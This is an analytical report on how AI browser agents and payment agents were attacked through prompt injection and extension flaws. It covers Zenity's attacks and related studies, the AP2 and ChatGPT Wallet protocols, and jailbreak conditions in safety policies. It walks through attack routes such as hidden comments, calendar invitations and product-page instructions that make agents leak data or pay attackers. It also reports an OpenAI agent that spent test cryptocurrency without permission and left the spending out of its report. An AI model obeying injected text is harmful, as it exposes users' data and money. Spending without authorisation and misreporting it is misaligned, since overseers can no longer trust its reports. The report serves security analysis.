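Most of the flaws that outside researchers reported in 2026 were ordinary extension flaws rather than prompt injections. In these flaws, the software around the model fails to check where a command came from, so a hostile website or another extension can give Claude orders as if it were the user. This can happen even when the model handles the request it receives correctly. Developers can fix these flaws with conventional code, and the attack success rates above do not measure them.

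VPNCentral describes a flaw in Claude in Chrome that Anthropic fixed in January 2026. Researchers at the security company Koi found that a malicious website could send instructions to Claude without a click from the user, and they said an attacker could use this to read files in Google Drive and steal access to Gmail. The result was the same as a successful prompt injection, but the cause was a software bug that Anthropic could patch.

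In the spring, the security company LayerX reported that attackers could hijack the extension and reach a user's data. According to LatestLY, LayerX informed Anthropic on 27 April, and Anthropic released a new version on 6 May. LayerX said the fix was partial and that some attacks still worked, particularly when Claude was acting without asking for permission.

Manifold Security found in July that part of the problem remained. Constantin (2026) reports in *AI agent security* that another extension installed in the same browser could make Claude read the user's Gmail, Google Docs and calendar. Manifold rated the flaw high in severity by default, when the user still had to approve the task, and critical for people who had turned on "Act without asking", because Claude then read the data silently. The Hacker News (2026) examined the extension, confirmed the finding and reported that there was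 no patch as of 14 July, more than two months after Anthropic's fix in May.

Three weeks after general availability, a researcher showed that a single method could hijack the AI assistants in five browser products, including Claude in Chrome. *Une simple extension peut détourner votre IA et voler vos données* (Loupia, 2026) reports that the attacking extension needed only the permissions people routinely give an ad blocker. *BragJack Shows How Malicious Extensions Can Hijack AI Browser Agents* (Ofonagoro, 2026) lists the same five products. Such attacks reach only people who have installed a malicious extension, so they threaten fewer users than a hostile email does. But the action classifier may offer little protection against them, because it checks whether Claude's actions match the request, and they will match even if the request is forged.

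The security company Zenity criticised the approval step on other grounds. ThaiCERT's *Chrome Extension “Claude” Poses Security Risks* reports Zenity's view that Claude might go beyond what the user meant to approve, and that people who approve requests all day stop reading them. The second point is a fair argument for letting a classifier approve routine actions, since repetition does not affect how it checks them. But an attentive user has information that the classifier lacks, such as whether he asked for his calendar to be read.

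The Gray Swan benchmark is the nearest thing to an outside measure of prompt injection, but it tests Claude models without the extension's safeguards. Anthropic reported a July 2026 rate of 2.0% for Opus 5, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8. These results support the claim that the models improved, but the benchmark does not test the probes or the action classifier, which Anthropic's figure of 0% depends on.

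### Did Anthropic keep its condition?

The answer depends first on when the extension became "more widely available". In the plain sense of the words, that happened on 16 September 2025, when the number of users rose tenfold. Anthropic could reply that 10,000 people from a waitlist were still a pilot. That reply is weaker for November, when every Max subscriber got access, and hardly works at all for December. The beta was a wider release, even though the label warned people that the product was unfinished. The label did nothing to protect their email, and by some point in the beta 3 million people had the extension.

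It is impossible to tell whether the September expansions met the condition, because Anthropic did not say when it introduced its improved safeguards. Its later tests with the August safeguards found rates of 10.7% for Sonnet 4 and 10.8% for Sonnet 4.5, barely below the original 11.2%. If those safeguards were still in place in September, Anthropic widened access before the rates had fallen much. It may, however, have introduced some of the improved safeguards by then.

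For November, Anthropic met the condition by its own measure. A rate of 1.4% is much closer to zero than 10.7%, and Anthropic tested both set-ups against the same attacker. The later result of 16.7% does not change this, because the condition was about "these percentages", which came from Anthropic's own tests. But the condition was meant to protect users from attackers, who could use other methods. The extension that Anthropic offered to every paying customer in December failed more often on the harder test than the version it considered unfit for wide release in August had failed on an easier one. The extension had not become worse, since the attacks were much stronger, but Anthropic had overestimated how much it had improved.

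By general availability, the evidence that Anthropic had met its condition was stronger. Professional attacks succeeded between 0% and 0.3% of the time, and both the models and the safeguards had improved. This too counts as kept on the developer's own measure, since nobody outside the company had published a test of the whole system. Anthropic never identified the vulnerabilities that "remain to be fixed", so no one can check whether it fixed them. If they included ordinary extension flaws, the July and September findings count against it. Anthropic discussed only prompt injection when it explained why it was confident enough to release the extension.

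Anthropic's advice to users is more cautious than its announcement. *Use Claude in Chrome safely* still describes the extension as "in beta in the Chrome browser" and says the risk "is not zero". It strongly advises against using Claude to manage financial accounts, process medical information or interact with sites that contain other people's personal information. Almost any inbox contains such information, yet the announcement used drafting email replies as its example. Users remain responsible for any purchase Claude makes on their behalf. The advice is sensible, but the amount of it suggests that the extension is not safe enough for general use.

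Anthropic deserves credit for publishing the 16.7% figure. If it had retired the old test and reported only the new models' results, outsiders could not have known how poorly the 2025 safeguards performed against stronger attacks. OpenAI published no success rate for the complete Atlas agent. The condition also seems to have influenced Anthropic's work, since the company cited the improved defences both when it opened the beta to all Max users and when it ended the beta.

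The condition did little to delay wider access. Every paying customer could use the extension within four months, and the year's wait for general availability mostly postponed a change in the default settings. A stricter condition would have specified a maximum attack success rate, the test used to measure it, and a limit on users until the extension passed. If Anthropic had promised to stay at 1,000 users until fewer than 1% of professional red-teamers' attacks succeeded, the extension would probably have remained a pilot well into 2026.

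## Comet, Copilot and Gemini: flaws reported as fixed

Perplexity, Microsoft and Google gave AI assistants access to people's browsers and email without first promising, as Anthropic did for Claude in Chrome, to reduce attack rates. They later said they had fixed individual flaws that researchers reported. These claims are easier to check than forecasts because anyone with the product can try the attack again.

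### Comet and Brave's retest

The AI search company Perplexity released the Comet browser on 9 July 2025 to subscribers paying $200 a month, and made it free in October. Comet's assistant can read pages and act on sites where the user is logged in. On 25 July Brave, which makes a rival browser, told Perplexity that a single Reddit comment could make the assistant act against its user. In Chaikin and Sahib's demonstration, described in *Agentic Browser Security*, a user asked Comet to summarise the page containing the comment. With no further input, Comet gave the attacker the user's email address and a one-time login code from the user's Gmail, which were enough to take over the user's Perplexity account.

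Perplexity made a first fix within two days. Brave retested it on 28 July, found it incomplete and sent more details. Brave tested again on 13 August, found that the flaw "appears to be patched", and published its findings a week later. A Perplexity spokesperson told reporters that the company had fixed the vulnerability. But Brave kept testing after publication, found that Perplexity "still hasn't fully mitigated the kind of attack described here", and reported the problem again.

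The first fix lasted a day. The second time, Brave also said the flaw was fixed, but it could still be exploited. Brave was developing its own browsing agent and had every reason to look hard for faults in a competitor's, but a retest can only show that the attacks someone tried have stopped working.

Brave reported more flaws in Comet and another AI browser that October. Willison said Brave's post did not make clear whether the companies had dealt with them. In *Prompt injections in agentic browsers*, Sahib, Brave's head of privacy and security, says the later findings proved that the first "wasn't a one-off case of bad security practices".

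### The block on local files

Perplexity's most thorough repair followed a report from Zenity, the security company that also tested Atlas. Zenity Labs' *PerplexedBrowser* describes how a calendar invitation could make Comet send files from the user's computer to an attacker. The user only had to ask Comet to accept the meeting. In one version of the attack, Comet warned the user after it had sent the data, and in another it gave no warning.

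Zenity reported this on 22 October 2025, and Perplexity issued a fix on 23 January 2026. Perplexity changed the browser's code so that the agent could not open local files, whatever its instructions, rather than relying on the model to refuse. Users could still open the files themselves. Zenity Labs praised the company for treating its own agent as untrusted.

Four days later, Zenity confirmed that the original attack no longer worked, but then reached the same files using a different form of address. Perplexity patched this too, and Zenity accepted the fix on 13 February. However, Zenity's later summary, *PleaseFix Vulnerabilities*, reports a second bypass.

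These look like ordinary programming mistakes, in which the block recognised some ways of writing a file's address and missed others. Programmers can eventually get such a block right, but no one can say the same about training a model to spot hostile text. The block also protects only local files. A similar invitation could lead Comet into the user's 1Password account, which stores their passwords, because 1Password's browser extension stays unlocked for up to eight hours by default. According to The Decoder's *A calendar invite is all it took to hijack Perplexity's Comet browser*, users had to turn on the protections against this themselves, such as the setting that bars Comet from sensitive sites. Users who left these settings off because they had read that Perplexity had fixed Comet were still exposed.

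The case also weakens Anthropic's assurance that real attackers can rarely practice. Zenity Labs opened two Google accounts, one for the attacker and one for the victim, and revised the invitation until it worked reliably with a wide range of requests. After that, one attempt on the real target was enough. Anyone can practice this way on a browser that is free to download, although Zenity concedes that the developer might notice the repeated attempts.

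### One route and the whole class

A prompt injection needs a way in, such as a calendar invitation, and a harmful action for the agent to take, such as opening a private file. An agent with five ways in and six harmful actions would have 30 combinations, or routes. Fixing one route would leave 29. Blocking one action in code, as Perplexity tried to do with local files, would close five routes and leave 25. Removing the whole class of flaw would mean stopping the model from ever mistaking content for instructions.

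So a company can truthfully say "we fixed it" after blocking one attack route, even though the same class of attack still works by other routes. People often take the statement to mean that the whole class is fixed. In ordinary software they would often be right, since a parameterised query prevents SQL injection wherever a programmer uses one. Security researchers also give flaws names and catalogue numbers, which makes each one look like a single problem that is either open or fixed. Most people who read about a fix want to know whether they can now connect their email, and they can't learn that from a statement about one route, however accurate.

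### EchoLeak and Microsoft's warnings

Microsoft 365 Copilot has been on general sale to businesses since November 2023, and from the start it has answered questions using the customer's emails, documents and chats. By August 2025, the number of paid seats had grown tenfold in 17 months, according to Zenity.

In June 2025 the security company Aim Security published a flaw in Microsoft's Copilot that it called EchoLeak. An outsider could send an employee an email, and when the employee later asked Copilot about something related, Copilot could leak any internal information it could reach. The employee did not have to click on anything. Aim had told Microsoft in January. By Aim's account, Microsoft attempted a fix in April and found related problems in May, so Aim held back its report until the work was finished. Microsoft rated the flaw critical and said that it had fully mitigated it on its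 own servers and knew of no affected customers.

This claim deserves the verdict "kept" for EchoLeak, since the people who found the flaw were satisfied with the repair. But the class of flaw remained, and each of Microsoft's sound repairs was followed by the discovery of another route. Johann Rehberger, who later attacked Operator, had published a different way of getting data out of Copilot in August 2024, before EchoLeak and after Microsoft had repaired it. In October 2025 the researcher Adam Logue described a document that could make the same assistant leak a user's recent emails, a flaw Microsoft had repaired the month before.

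Microsoft was more open about this class of flaw when it described its agents for Windows. An experimental feature lets the agents work in apps and with files in a user's personal folders. In November 2025, Microsoft warned users that text hidden in a document or on the screen could override an agent's instructions, which could lead to data theft or malware installation. It added that the models could hallucinate. Microsoft left the feature off by default, allowed only administrators to turn it on, and advised people to do so only if they understood the security implications.

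This disclaimer came five months after the claim that EchoLeak was fixed, and the two statements are consistent. But someone who had read only the earlier statement might reasonably have thought that Microsoft had solved the problem. Microsoft would have served its customers better by including the warning with that statement.

### Bard, Gemini and the design for Chrome

Google connected its chatbot Bard to Gmail, Docs and Drive on 19 September 2023. The same day, Rehberger and two colleagues reported that a shared document could make Bard leak the user's conversation. Google fixed the flaw within a month.

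Calendar invitations have been a recurring problem for Google's Gemini, which was called Bard until 2024. In February 2025 researchers told Google that an invitation could make Gemini delete appointments or operate the lights and windows of a connected home. By the time they published in August, Google had added new defences. In January 2026 the security company Miggo showed that an invitation could still make Gemini reveal the details of a user's private meetings, and Google fixed that too. The earlier defences may well have stopped the attacks they were built for, but they had not made it safe for Gemini to read invitations.

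Google published a more ambitious design in December 2025, before it let Gemini act on websites in its Chrome browser. It called indirect prompt injection the main new threat to browsers of this kind. In the design, a second model checks each action the agent proposes and can veto any that doesn't serve the user's goal. It receives a description of the action but not the web page, so text hidden in the page can't reach it directly. The design also limits which sites the agent can read, and which it can act on, to those relevant to the task. This should make it harder for an injection on a recipe site to reach the user's bank. The agent also has to ask the user before it buys something, sends a message or signs in with a saved password.

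Several of these ideas resemble advice Chaikin and Sahib gave in August. They recommended checking each action independently against the user's request and requiring confirmation for sensitive steps. They also suggested keeping agents out of ordinary browsing, since a browser doesn't need permission to send email to summarise a Reddit page.

The design addresses this class of flaw better than any single repair, because it makes many attack routes harder at once. But Google gave no attack success rate for the complete system. In January 2026, about seven weeks after describing the design, Google began offering the agent to paying subscribers in the United States.

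### The August 2026 test

On 5 August 2026, at the Black Hat security conference, Zenity presented working attacks on each of five browser agents. This was a better test of this class of flaw than any retest of an old one, because the researchers could look for any route that still worked.

| Product | What Zenity made it do |
|---|---|
| Claude in Chrome | Copy the user's Gmail, share the whole Google Drive, take over Slack, X and Claude accounts |
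| Gemini in Chrome | Delete live servers in the user's Amazon cloud account, hand over control of the computer |
| Copilot in Edge | Leak the user's private browsing history, corrupt a database |
| Perplexity Comet | Leak local files, take over the password vault, hand over control of the computer |
| ChatGPT Atlas | Message all the user's WhatsApp contacts, give an attacker access to private source code |

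Zenity's own summary is the source for all of these outcomes. Antipov reports about 20 problems in total and says the other four products were even more vulnerable than Atlas.

Protections that ask the user for approval did not always help. Notebookcheck's *Claude, Gemini, Comet* reports that the attack on Claude worked in the mode where it is supposed to ask before acting. Limits written in code also had gaps. Gemini and Edge had restrictions meant to keep their agents away from services running on the user's own machine, but Zenity quickly got around them, much as it had with Comet's block on files. Poireault relays a warning from security researcher Ariel Fogel that lists of approved commands have sometimes made an attack easier because they already included the commands the hijacked agent needed.

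In the attack that deleted the servers, Zenity had planted false entries in the browsing history, and Gemini treated them as facts about the user. This points to another possible weakness in Google's design, because a second model that compares actions with the user's goal may not catch an attack that changes how the agent interprets that goal.

Zenity's results show that the attacks are possible, but not how often they would succeed. The company reported several of the attacks months before the conference, so the results are better evidence about the versions of late 2025 and early 2026 than about those of August. Zenity had an obvious interest in alarming results, since it sells protection for AI agents. According to its own account of the event, it announced $125 million in new funding in the week of the conference. PointGuard AI's *PleaseFix Hijacks Agentic Browsers Without User Approval*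 notes that there is little sign that criminals were using these methods widely.

Other teams got similar results, so Zenity's commercial interest is unlikely to explain them. *AI browsers were tricked into revealing passwords with a shockingly simple approach* (Horne, 2026) reports a test by the security company LayerX in which all six tools leaked data. *Yet another research breaks the hype bubble for AI browsers* (Priyadarshini, 2026) reports another test, in which four of seven browsers were vulnerable. The other three resisted that attack, so defences do help against particular routes of attack, but the class of flaw persisted.

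### What the companies replied

Zenity told all five companies about its findings before publishing them. Some issued fixes, while others argued that their products were working as intended, according to CTech's *Israeli researchers uncover zero-click attacks targeting AI browsers*. Anthropic classed the reports about Claude as "informative", according to SecurityWeek's *Zero-Click AI Browser Hacking*. Programmes that collect such reports usually use this label for information that is useful but doesn't require a fix.

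OpenAI acknowledged the findings on Atlas. SecurityWeek said in August that the flaws remained unpatched, though OpenAI had told others that it had strengthened the browser's defences. Both statements can be true, because better training makes every kind of injection less likely to succeed, but an attacker may still get through by the original route with enough attempts.

Companies had split in the same way after an earlier round of Zenity's research in 2025. OpenAI and the team behind Microsoft's Copilot Studio issued patches, while other developers declined and called the behaviour intended. Late that year, according to SlashGear's *AI Browsers Face A New Kind Of Attack*, the security company Cato Networks got Copilot, Comet and Gemini to show wrong medicine doses to a person visiting a genuine pharmaceutical site. Microsoft and Perplexity fixed the flaw, but Google classed it as intended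 behaviour.

Calling the behaviour "intended" is partly fair, because people want an agent that can read one site and act on another, and no patch can remove that ability without removing the product. The word still sounds like an evasion, since no user intends to share a Google Drive with a stranger, but a company that uses it has at least stopped implying that a patch will end the behaviour. Zenity's co-founder Michael Bargury writes of the five products in *PleaseFix* (Bargury, 2026), "These are design choices, not vulnerabilities," and complains that their main protection is the model's safety training. He and the companies mostly agree on how the agents work, but they disagree about whether a company should sell one in that state.

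### How the fix claims did

| Product and flaw | Access began | Reported | Repair | What later tests found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bard, leaked conversations | September 2023 | September 2023 | October 2023 | Original attack stopped working |
| Microsoft 365 Copilot, EchoLeak | November 2023 | January 2025 | By June 2025 | Repair held, but a document could also leak emails |
| Gemini, calendar invitations | September 2023, as Bard | February 2025 | By August 2025 | A different invitation worked in January 2026 |
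| Comet, account takeover | July 2025 | 25 July 2025 | 27 July 2025 | Incomplete on 28 July, and again after 20 August |
| Comet, local files | July 2025 | 22 October 2025 | 23 January 2026 | Bypassed on 27 January, repaired in February, bypassed again |

The claimed fixes for Bard and EchoLeak worked, if the claims are read narrowly. Perplexity said it had fixed account takeover, but Brave found that the same kind of attack still worked afterward. Perplexity's first block on access to local files also failed, and although Zenity accepted the February version, that version had a flaw too. The Gemini fix is harder to judge. Miggo's attack was new but, like the earlier ones, arrived through an invitation, so the verdict depends on whether Google had claimed to stop particular invitations or malicious invitations in general.

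Perplexity looks worst here partly because Brave and Zenity retested its fixes and published dated accounts of those retests. A company whose fixes nobody rechecks will look better than it should. Comet's block on local files was also a more serious attempt at a lasting fix than most, even though it has the most recorded failures.

Comparing these three companies' products with Claude in Chrome and Atlas gives reason not to read too much into a promise. Claude in Chrome had a release condition and Atlas had several disclaimers, while Comet, Copilot in Edge and Gemini in Chrome reached users without a comparable condition. Zenity hijacked all five. Five products are too few to show that a release condition makes no difference, and Zenity did not measure how hard each attack was. But its ranking does not support the idea that the product with the condition was the safest, since it put Atlas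 ahead of Claude in Chrome.

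## Giving agents the power to pay

The browser agents that Zenity attacked could buy things by filling in a shop's checkout page, as a person would. From 2025, technology companies and card networks also built payment systems for agents. These systems mainly limit what a fooled agent can spend, and do little to stop someone from fooling it.

### From Instant Checkout to ChatGPT Wallet

Mastercard and Visa announced schemes for payments by AI agents in April 2025, when Alexa+ could already order goods on a customer's stored card. OpenAI followed on 29 September with Instant Checkout, which let people in the US, including those on the free plan, buy from Etsy sellers inside ChatGPT. The user tapped a button and confirmed the order, shipping and payment details. OpenAI said in *Buy it in ChatGPT* (2025) that users "explicitly confirm each step before any action is taken" and that each payment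 token would work only for a specific amount and merchant. The announcement does not mention prompt injection or the chance of ChatGPT describing a product wrongly.

OpenAI removed Instant Checkout from ChatGPT on 4 March 2026, according to Forrester's *Power Couple OpenAI + Amazon May Have Just Won Consumer Agentic Commerce*. Retail Systems' *OpenAI to pivot from ‘Instant Checkout’ ChatGPT feature months after launch* reports that OpenAI had expected more than a million Shopify merchants to join, but Shopify's president said the day before the removal that only about a dozen were selling through AI tools of any kind. Modern Retail's *What went wrong with ChatGPT’s Instant Checkout* (2026) attributes the change to "lackluster results". The reported reasons were commercial, so the withdrawal is not evidence of caution about security.

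OpenAI tried again on 13 November 2026 with ChatGPT Wallet, which it built with American Express, Mastercard and Visa. This time an agent does the shopping. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) presents it as the first wallet that hides the user's card details from agents and requires a security check for every purchase. OpenAI offered it first to US subscribers to ChatGPT Pro, through its dots agents. A Mastercard executive, quoted in Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Wallet With Amex, Mastercard and Visa* (2026), said that an agent's purchase should "strengthen, not bypass, the trust built into payments", which is too general to score as a promise.

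The card networks have also been cautious about how much authority shoppers will give agents. In PYMNTS's *Mastercard Bets Shoppers Will Trust AI Agents One Purchase at a Time* (2026), Mastercard's chief digital officer, Pablo Fourez, says people will have to gain confidence through use. A Visa executive told PYMNTS that agents raise new questions about identity, fraud controls and service after a sale.

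### Google's disclaimer

Google launched the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) on 16 September 2025 with backing from more than 60 merchants and financial institutions, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google’s Agent Payments Protocol provides a framework for AI* (2025). AP2 is an open set of rules for how agents, shops and payment companies exchange proof of what a user authorised.

An early security page, AP2's *Privacy and Security*, refers to "new risk factors that the protocol is designed to mitigate over time" but doesn't mention prompt injection. A later page, AP2's *Security and Privacy Considerations*, contains one of the industry's plainest disclaimers. It states that AP2 "assumes that preventing prompt injection attacks is infeasible" and treats every language model and agent as a potential attacker.

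The blunt wording comes from version 0.2, which Google released in April 2026. The same version lets agents pay while the user is away. Google's example was an agent that buys limited-run tickets the moment they go on sale. So Google gave agents more freedom while conceding that it could not stop people from fooling them, much as OpenAI did with Atlas. Google also donated AP2 to an industry association, the FIDO Alliance (2026), which is writing common standards that draw on AP2 and a Mastercard system called Verifiable Intent.

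### One purchase, step by step

Suppose a user asks an agent to buy a specific pair of running shoes for at most $120. *Beyond the Mandate* (Aviv, Gandh and colleagues, 2026) describes what happens under AP2 if the user stays to approve the purchase.

The agent finds the shoes, and the shop sends back a checkout with the item, the price and a digital signature, which only the shop can produce but others can verify. Software then computes a hash of the signed checkout, a short code that changes if anyone alters the contents. The agent picks one of the user's cards and drafts two documents, called mandates, which both contain this hash. One authorises the purchase and goes to the shop, and the other authorises the payment and goes to the companies that handle the money.

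Next, the user sees the mandates on a screen that no language model controls. If the user approves, the system signs them. The company that holds the user's card details checks the payment mandate and issues a token, a temporary substitute for the card number that is valid only for this purchase. The shop confirms that the mandate matches the checkout it signed, and its payment processor checks the token and takes the money. The agent receives receipts.

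A user who wants to leave before the purchase instead signs a set of limits, such as a top price of $120 and a list of acceptable shops. The agent later signs the final mandates with its own key, and the shop and payment companies check the purchase against the limits.

ChatGPT Wallet looks similar from the user's side. *OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to be ‘safe and easy to use’* (Constantin, 2026) describes how the user reviews the items, the total and the card, then approves the purchase with a check such as Face ID. The card network issues a token only after this approval. The wallet also keeps a record of what the user allowed the agent to buy.

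### What the checks stop

Most of the attacks in this table come from AP2's own list. The last one does not.

| Attack | Check | Result if everyone follows the rules |
|---|---|---|
| Someone changes the order after approval | The hash no longer matches | Blocked |
| The agent changes the amount or the payee | Payment companies check the signature and any limits | Blocked |
| A thief steals the payment token | The token works for one transaction | Useless for any other purchase |
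| The agent uses one set of limits for several purchases | The agent must wait for receipts, and payment companies may reject overlaps | Partly blocked |
| A product page steers the agent to a bad choice | Any limits the user set | Loss limited |
| The user approves without reading | None | Not blocked |

In the fourth attack, an agent with a $120 limit could spend $360 by using the full limit at three shops at once. AP2 instructs the agent's language model not to do this, although the same page treats the model as a potential attacker. Payment companies can also reject the extra purchases, but AP2 doesn't require them to.

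The confirmation screen protects a user who reads it from an unexpected total or a strange shop. It gives less protection against a bad choice, because it shows what the agent picked but not what it passed over. A hallucination can also get through. If the agent wrongly tells the user that the shoes are waterproof, the mandate will still record an order for shoes that leak. According to AP2's introduction, signed proof of intent works by "directly addressing the risk of agent error or hallucination". The proof helps settle disputes about who approved what, but it can't make the agent's advice correct.

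### Tests of the protocols

The first published attacks on AP2 targeted the agent's choices and did not require breaking a signature. In *Whispers of Wealth*, Debi, Zhu and Sen Gupta (2026) built a shopping agent on Gemini 2.5 Flash and asked it for outdoor basketball shoes. When they hid an instruction in one product's description, the agent ranked that product first in all ten trials, and in six of them the ranking clearly contradicted the user's request. Without the instruction, this never happened. In another ten trials, a malicious user tried to persuade the agent to reveal other customers' data and succeeded twice.

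Ten trials of one request is a small sample, and ten successes are compatible with a true success rate as low as about 74%. The user would also still have had to approve buying the shoes.

A larger study, *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision* (Louck, Dvir and Stulman, September 2026), tested three attacks delivered through text that a dishonest shop controls. It tested them mainly on the small Gemini models that AP2's sample agents use by default.

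| What the shop's text made the agent do | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Look up another user's payment methods | 90% |
| Build an order that differs from what the user saw | 56% |
| Pick a dearer product because of a claim about stock or product lineage | 73.3% |

The third attack is the hardest to defend against because it contains no instruction that a model could be trained to ignore. It only makes a false claim, such as that the cheaper shoes have sold out. A human shopper might also believe a shop that lied about its stock, so this attack is closer to false advertising than to prompt injection in the strict sense. It worked to some extent on all 17 Google models in the study and on Google's consumer assistant. But it succeeded only 1.2% of the time against one model from another company, so developers can apparently train models to resist it.

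Louck and colleagues also built a defence outside the model. It prevents the agent from controlling the user's identity, so the agent can't look up anyone else's cards, and it compares each item in the order with the listing. This blocked the first two attacks without any false alarms. The defence can't detect the third attack, because the order matches the listing. At best, it can ask the user to confirm spending that the original request didn't authorise.

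Their most awkward finding for Google is that in AP2's sample code for purchases with the user present, the agent sets no limits, and the software treats any purchase as within the limits when none are set. AP2's security page argues that limits keep the worst case "strictly bounded" even if an agent chooses badly. The sample for when the user is away does set a price range and a list of payees. The first sample therefore relies mainly on the user reading the final order, and the second relies mainly on limits set in advance. A developer who copies the first sample has no protection if the user approves an order without reading it.

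Aviv and colleagues catalogued 48 threats to version 0.2 of AP2. Assuming no extra defences, they rated eight as high-risk in at least one kind of deployment, and they demonstrated attacks covering all eight. In a marketplace deployment, for example, the user may approve a purchase from a well-known site without learning which smaller seller will supply it. They found no complete public deployment of AP2 to test, so they built their own. Their results are therefore evidence about the design, since a bank or card network might add checks that a testbed lacks.

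The ordinary payment software has faults too. *Five Attacks on x402 Agentic Payment Protocol* (2026) examines x402, a system that Coinbase developed for cryptocurrency payments. The paper describes cheap ways to get a service without paying, or to make a customer pay and receive nothing, and proposes fixes.

### Websites that ask agents for money

By the summer of 2026, criminals were trying to get agents to pay. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, Mascellino (2026) reports two campaigns that the security company Zscaler found on real websites. One site posed as software documentation. Text hidden from human visitors told coding agents to fix an error by buying a $3 licence key, and explained how to send the money to the attacker's cryptocurrency wallet. The other site impersonated DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings, and told agents to treat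 it as the real one. The attackers had pushed both sites up the search rankings so that agents would find them.

Zscaler ran its own agent on the sites in a sandbox, using 26 models. Four made the payment, including versions of Google's Gemini and Meta's Llama. Two others, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, judged the fake DeBank legitimate, but only when they had no trusted reference for the real one.

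The attacks exist and work on some models. Mascellino reports no case of a real user's agent paying and gives no total for money lost, so how much the campaigns earned, if anything, is unknown.

The $3 price would pass almost any spending limit, and a busy programmer might approve it without thinking. A list of approved payees would block the payment. But the scam required payment in cryptocurrency, so AP2's checks would help only if the agent had no other way to pay.

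Agents can also misspend even when no scam website is involved. *OpenAI Agent Used Test Crypto Wallet Without Permission* (Ofonagoro, October 2026) described a research agent at OpenAI that spent test cryptocurrency without authorisation and left the spending out of its report. This is a good reason to keep spending controls and receipts outside the agent, as AP2 and ChatGPT Wallet try to do.

### Sound engineering

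Google and OpenAI gave agents the power to pay without showing that attackers couldn't fool them. There is a strong case that they were right, provided the limits on the agents work. David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre recommends relying on such limits against prompt injection in general. *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, takes a similar view. It describes defending models against injection as "ongoing work" for developers, and points the companies that deploy agents to established controls that don't depend on a model's judgement.

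Such controls also stay effective longer than training does. Anthropic's 2025 browser safeguards did far worse against attacks they had not been trained on, but a new style of attack doesn't help anyone forge a signature. Shops and banks have always accepted some fraud, which they keep tolerable with spending limits and refunds. If the most a user can lose is $120 at a shop he chose, he may reasonably decide the convenience is worth the risk.

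### Who bears the cost

Critics can accept all this and still object to who pays when an agent chooses badly. In *Your AI agent has a wallet. Who answers for its decisions?*, Wagman (2026) writes, "Authorization to spend is not authorization to judge." AP2's signed record shows that the user approved the shoes, but not that a false claim on the shop's page led the agent to them. In a dispute, the record would tend to help the shop and the card company against the user, and the developer of the fooled agent might not be involved. ChatGPT Wallet preserves card protections for "eligible disputes", such as over a defective item, but shoes that arrive in perfect condition and cost too much might not qualify.

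Limits on each purchase also do little to prevent small losses that add up across many shoppers. Suppose 100,000 agents visit a shop that falsely claims its cheaper shoes have sold out, and 73.3% of them pick a pair that costs $15 more. Together, the shoppers would lose about $1.1 million, though every order might be within its limit.

Merchants also have to handle the returns when an agent buys the wrong thing. Constantin reports that OpenAI's guide for businesses covers letting its agents through their firewalls, since fraud filters may block legitimate purchases. Those filters exist partly to stop automated buyers, so a shop that loosens them needs another way to recognise a hijacked agent. United Airlines said it would instead block agents from booking tickets, and Amazon stops them from buying on its site, though both may also want to keep direct contact with their customers.

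The engineering argument is stronger for theft, which signatures and tokens mostly prevent with little effort from the user. For bad choices, the critics are right that the design leaves the problem mainly to the user. This will matter more if users no longer confirm purchases. *Mastercard and Visa want AI bots at checkout* (Sataua, September 2026) found many shoppers still wary of giving agents the final say, but OpenAI expects users eventually to hand over purchases entirely, within limits on spending, categories or time periods. A developer that trusts its agent enough to offer this could promise to refund any purchase the agent was tricked into making, so that the company best able to reduce those losses would bear them.

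## Jailbreaks and the suspension of Claude Fable 5

A jailbreak can hurt people who have never used the product, because the user who breaks the safeguards may want help attacking someone else. By contrast, a shopping agent that falls for a false claim costs its own user money. Developers began setting release conditions for jailbreaks in 2023, well before they set any for prompt injection. The most public test of these conditions came in June 2026, when the US government intervened three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, and the model went offline for nearly three weeks.

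### Conditions in the safety policies

Developers set out these conditions in frontier safety policies, an idea the non-profit METR introduced in 2023. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* dates the first of these policies to September 2023 and lists twelve in total. Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) describes the usual procedure, in which a developer picks a capability that could enable serious harm, tests whether a model has it, and adds safeguards if it does.

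The first policy was Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. Its third safety level covered models that would substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with search engines or textbooks. Anthropic committed not to deploy such a model if adversarial testing by world-class experts showed any meaningful risk of such misuse. In October 2024, Anthropic changed the test to require safeguards that could withstand persistent attempts at misuse and make it highly unlikely that realistic attackers could consistently get seriously dangerous help. This test is easier to meet because it allows occasional failures.

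Anthropic first applied the stricter safeguards on 22 May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. It did so as a precaution, because it had not established that the model was over the danger threshold but could no longer rule it out. Classifiers screened conversations in real time for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic also monitored use afterwards, paid outsiders to report jailbreaks and tightened security around the model. The policy set no maximum success rate for jailbreaks, so at best Anthropic kept the condition by its own measure.

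OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of December 2023 was more definite, allowing OpenAI to release a model only if it rated the remaining risk "medium" or lower after adding safeguards. The April 2025 version instead allows the release of models with "high" capability if safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm, and requires safeguards during development for models with "critical" capability. OpenAI makes the judgement itself in both versions.

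GPT-6 Astra was the first model to reach the critical level in cybersecurity, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026). With the right tools, it can find unknown flaws in well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person directing each step. Before the release, OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet its stricter security requirements. In OpenAI's tests of cyber jailbreaks, Astra's training led it to refuse 91.5% of requests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Classifiers might have stopped some of the requests it didn't refuse. The pause suggests that the framework influenced OpenAI's decisions, but the framework doesn't specify whether a 91.5% refusal rate is enough.

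Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework requires an internal body to approve a written safety case before the general release of any model that has reached a critical capability level. If Google published the approvals, outsiders could check that they took place, but not that they were justified.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* concluded that such frameworks "have weak teeth" because they sometimes lack numerical thresholds, independent audits and clear authority to decide. It also urged Anthropic to reverse part of version 3.0 of its policy, which separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

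### The condition for Mythos-class models

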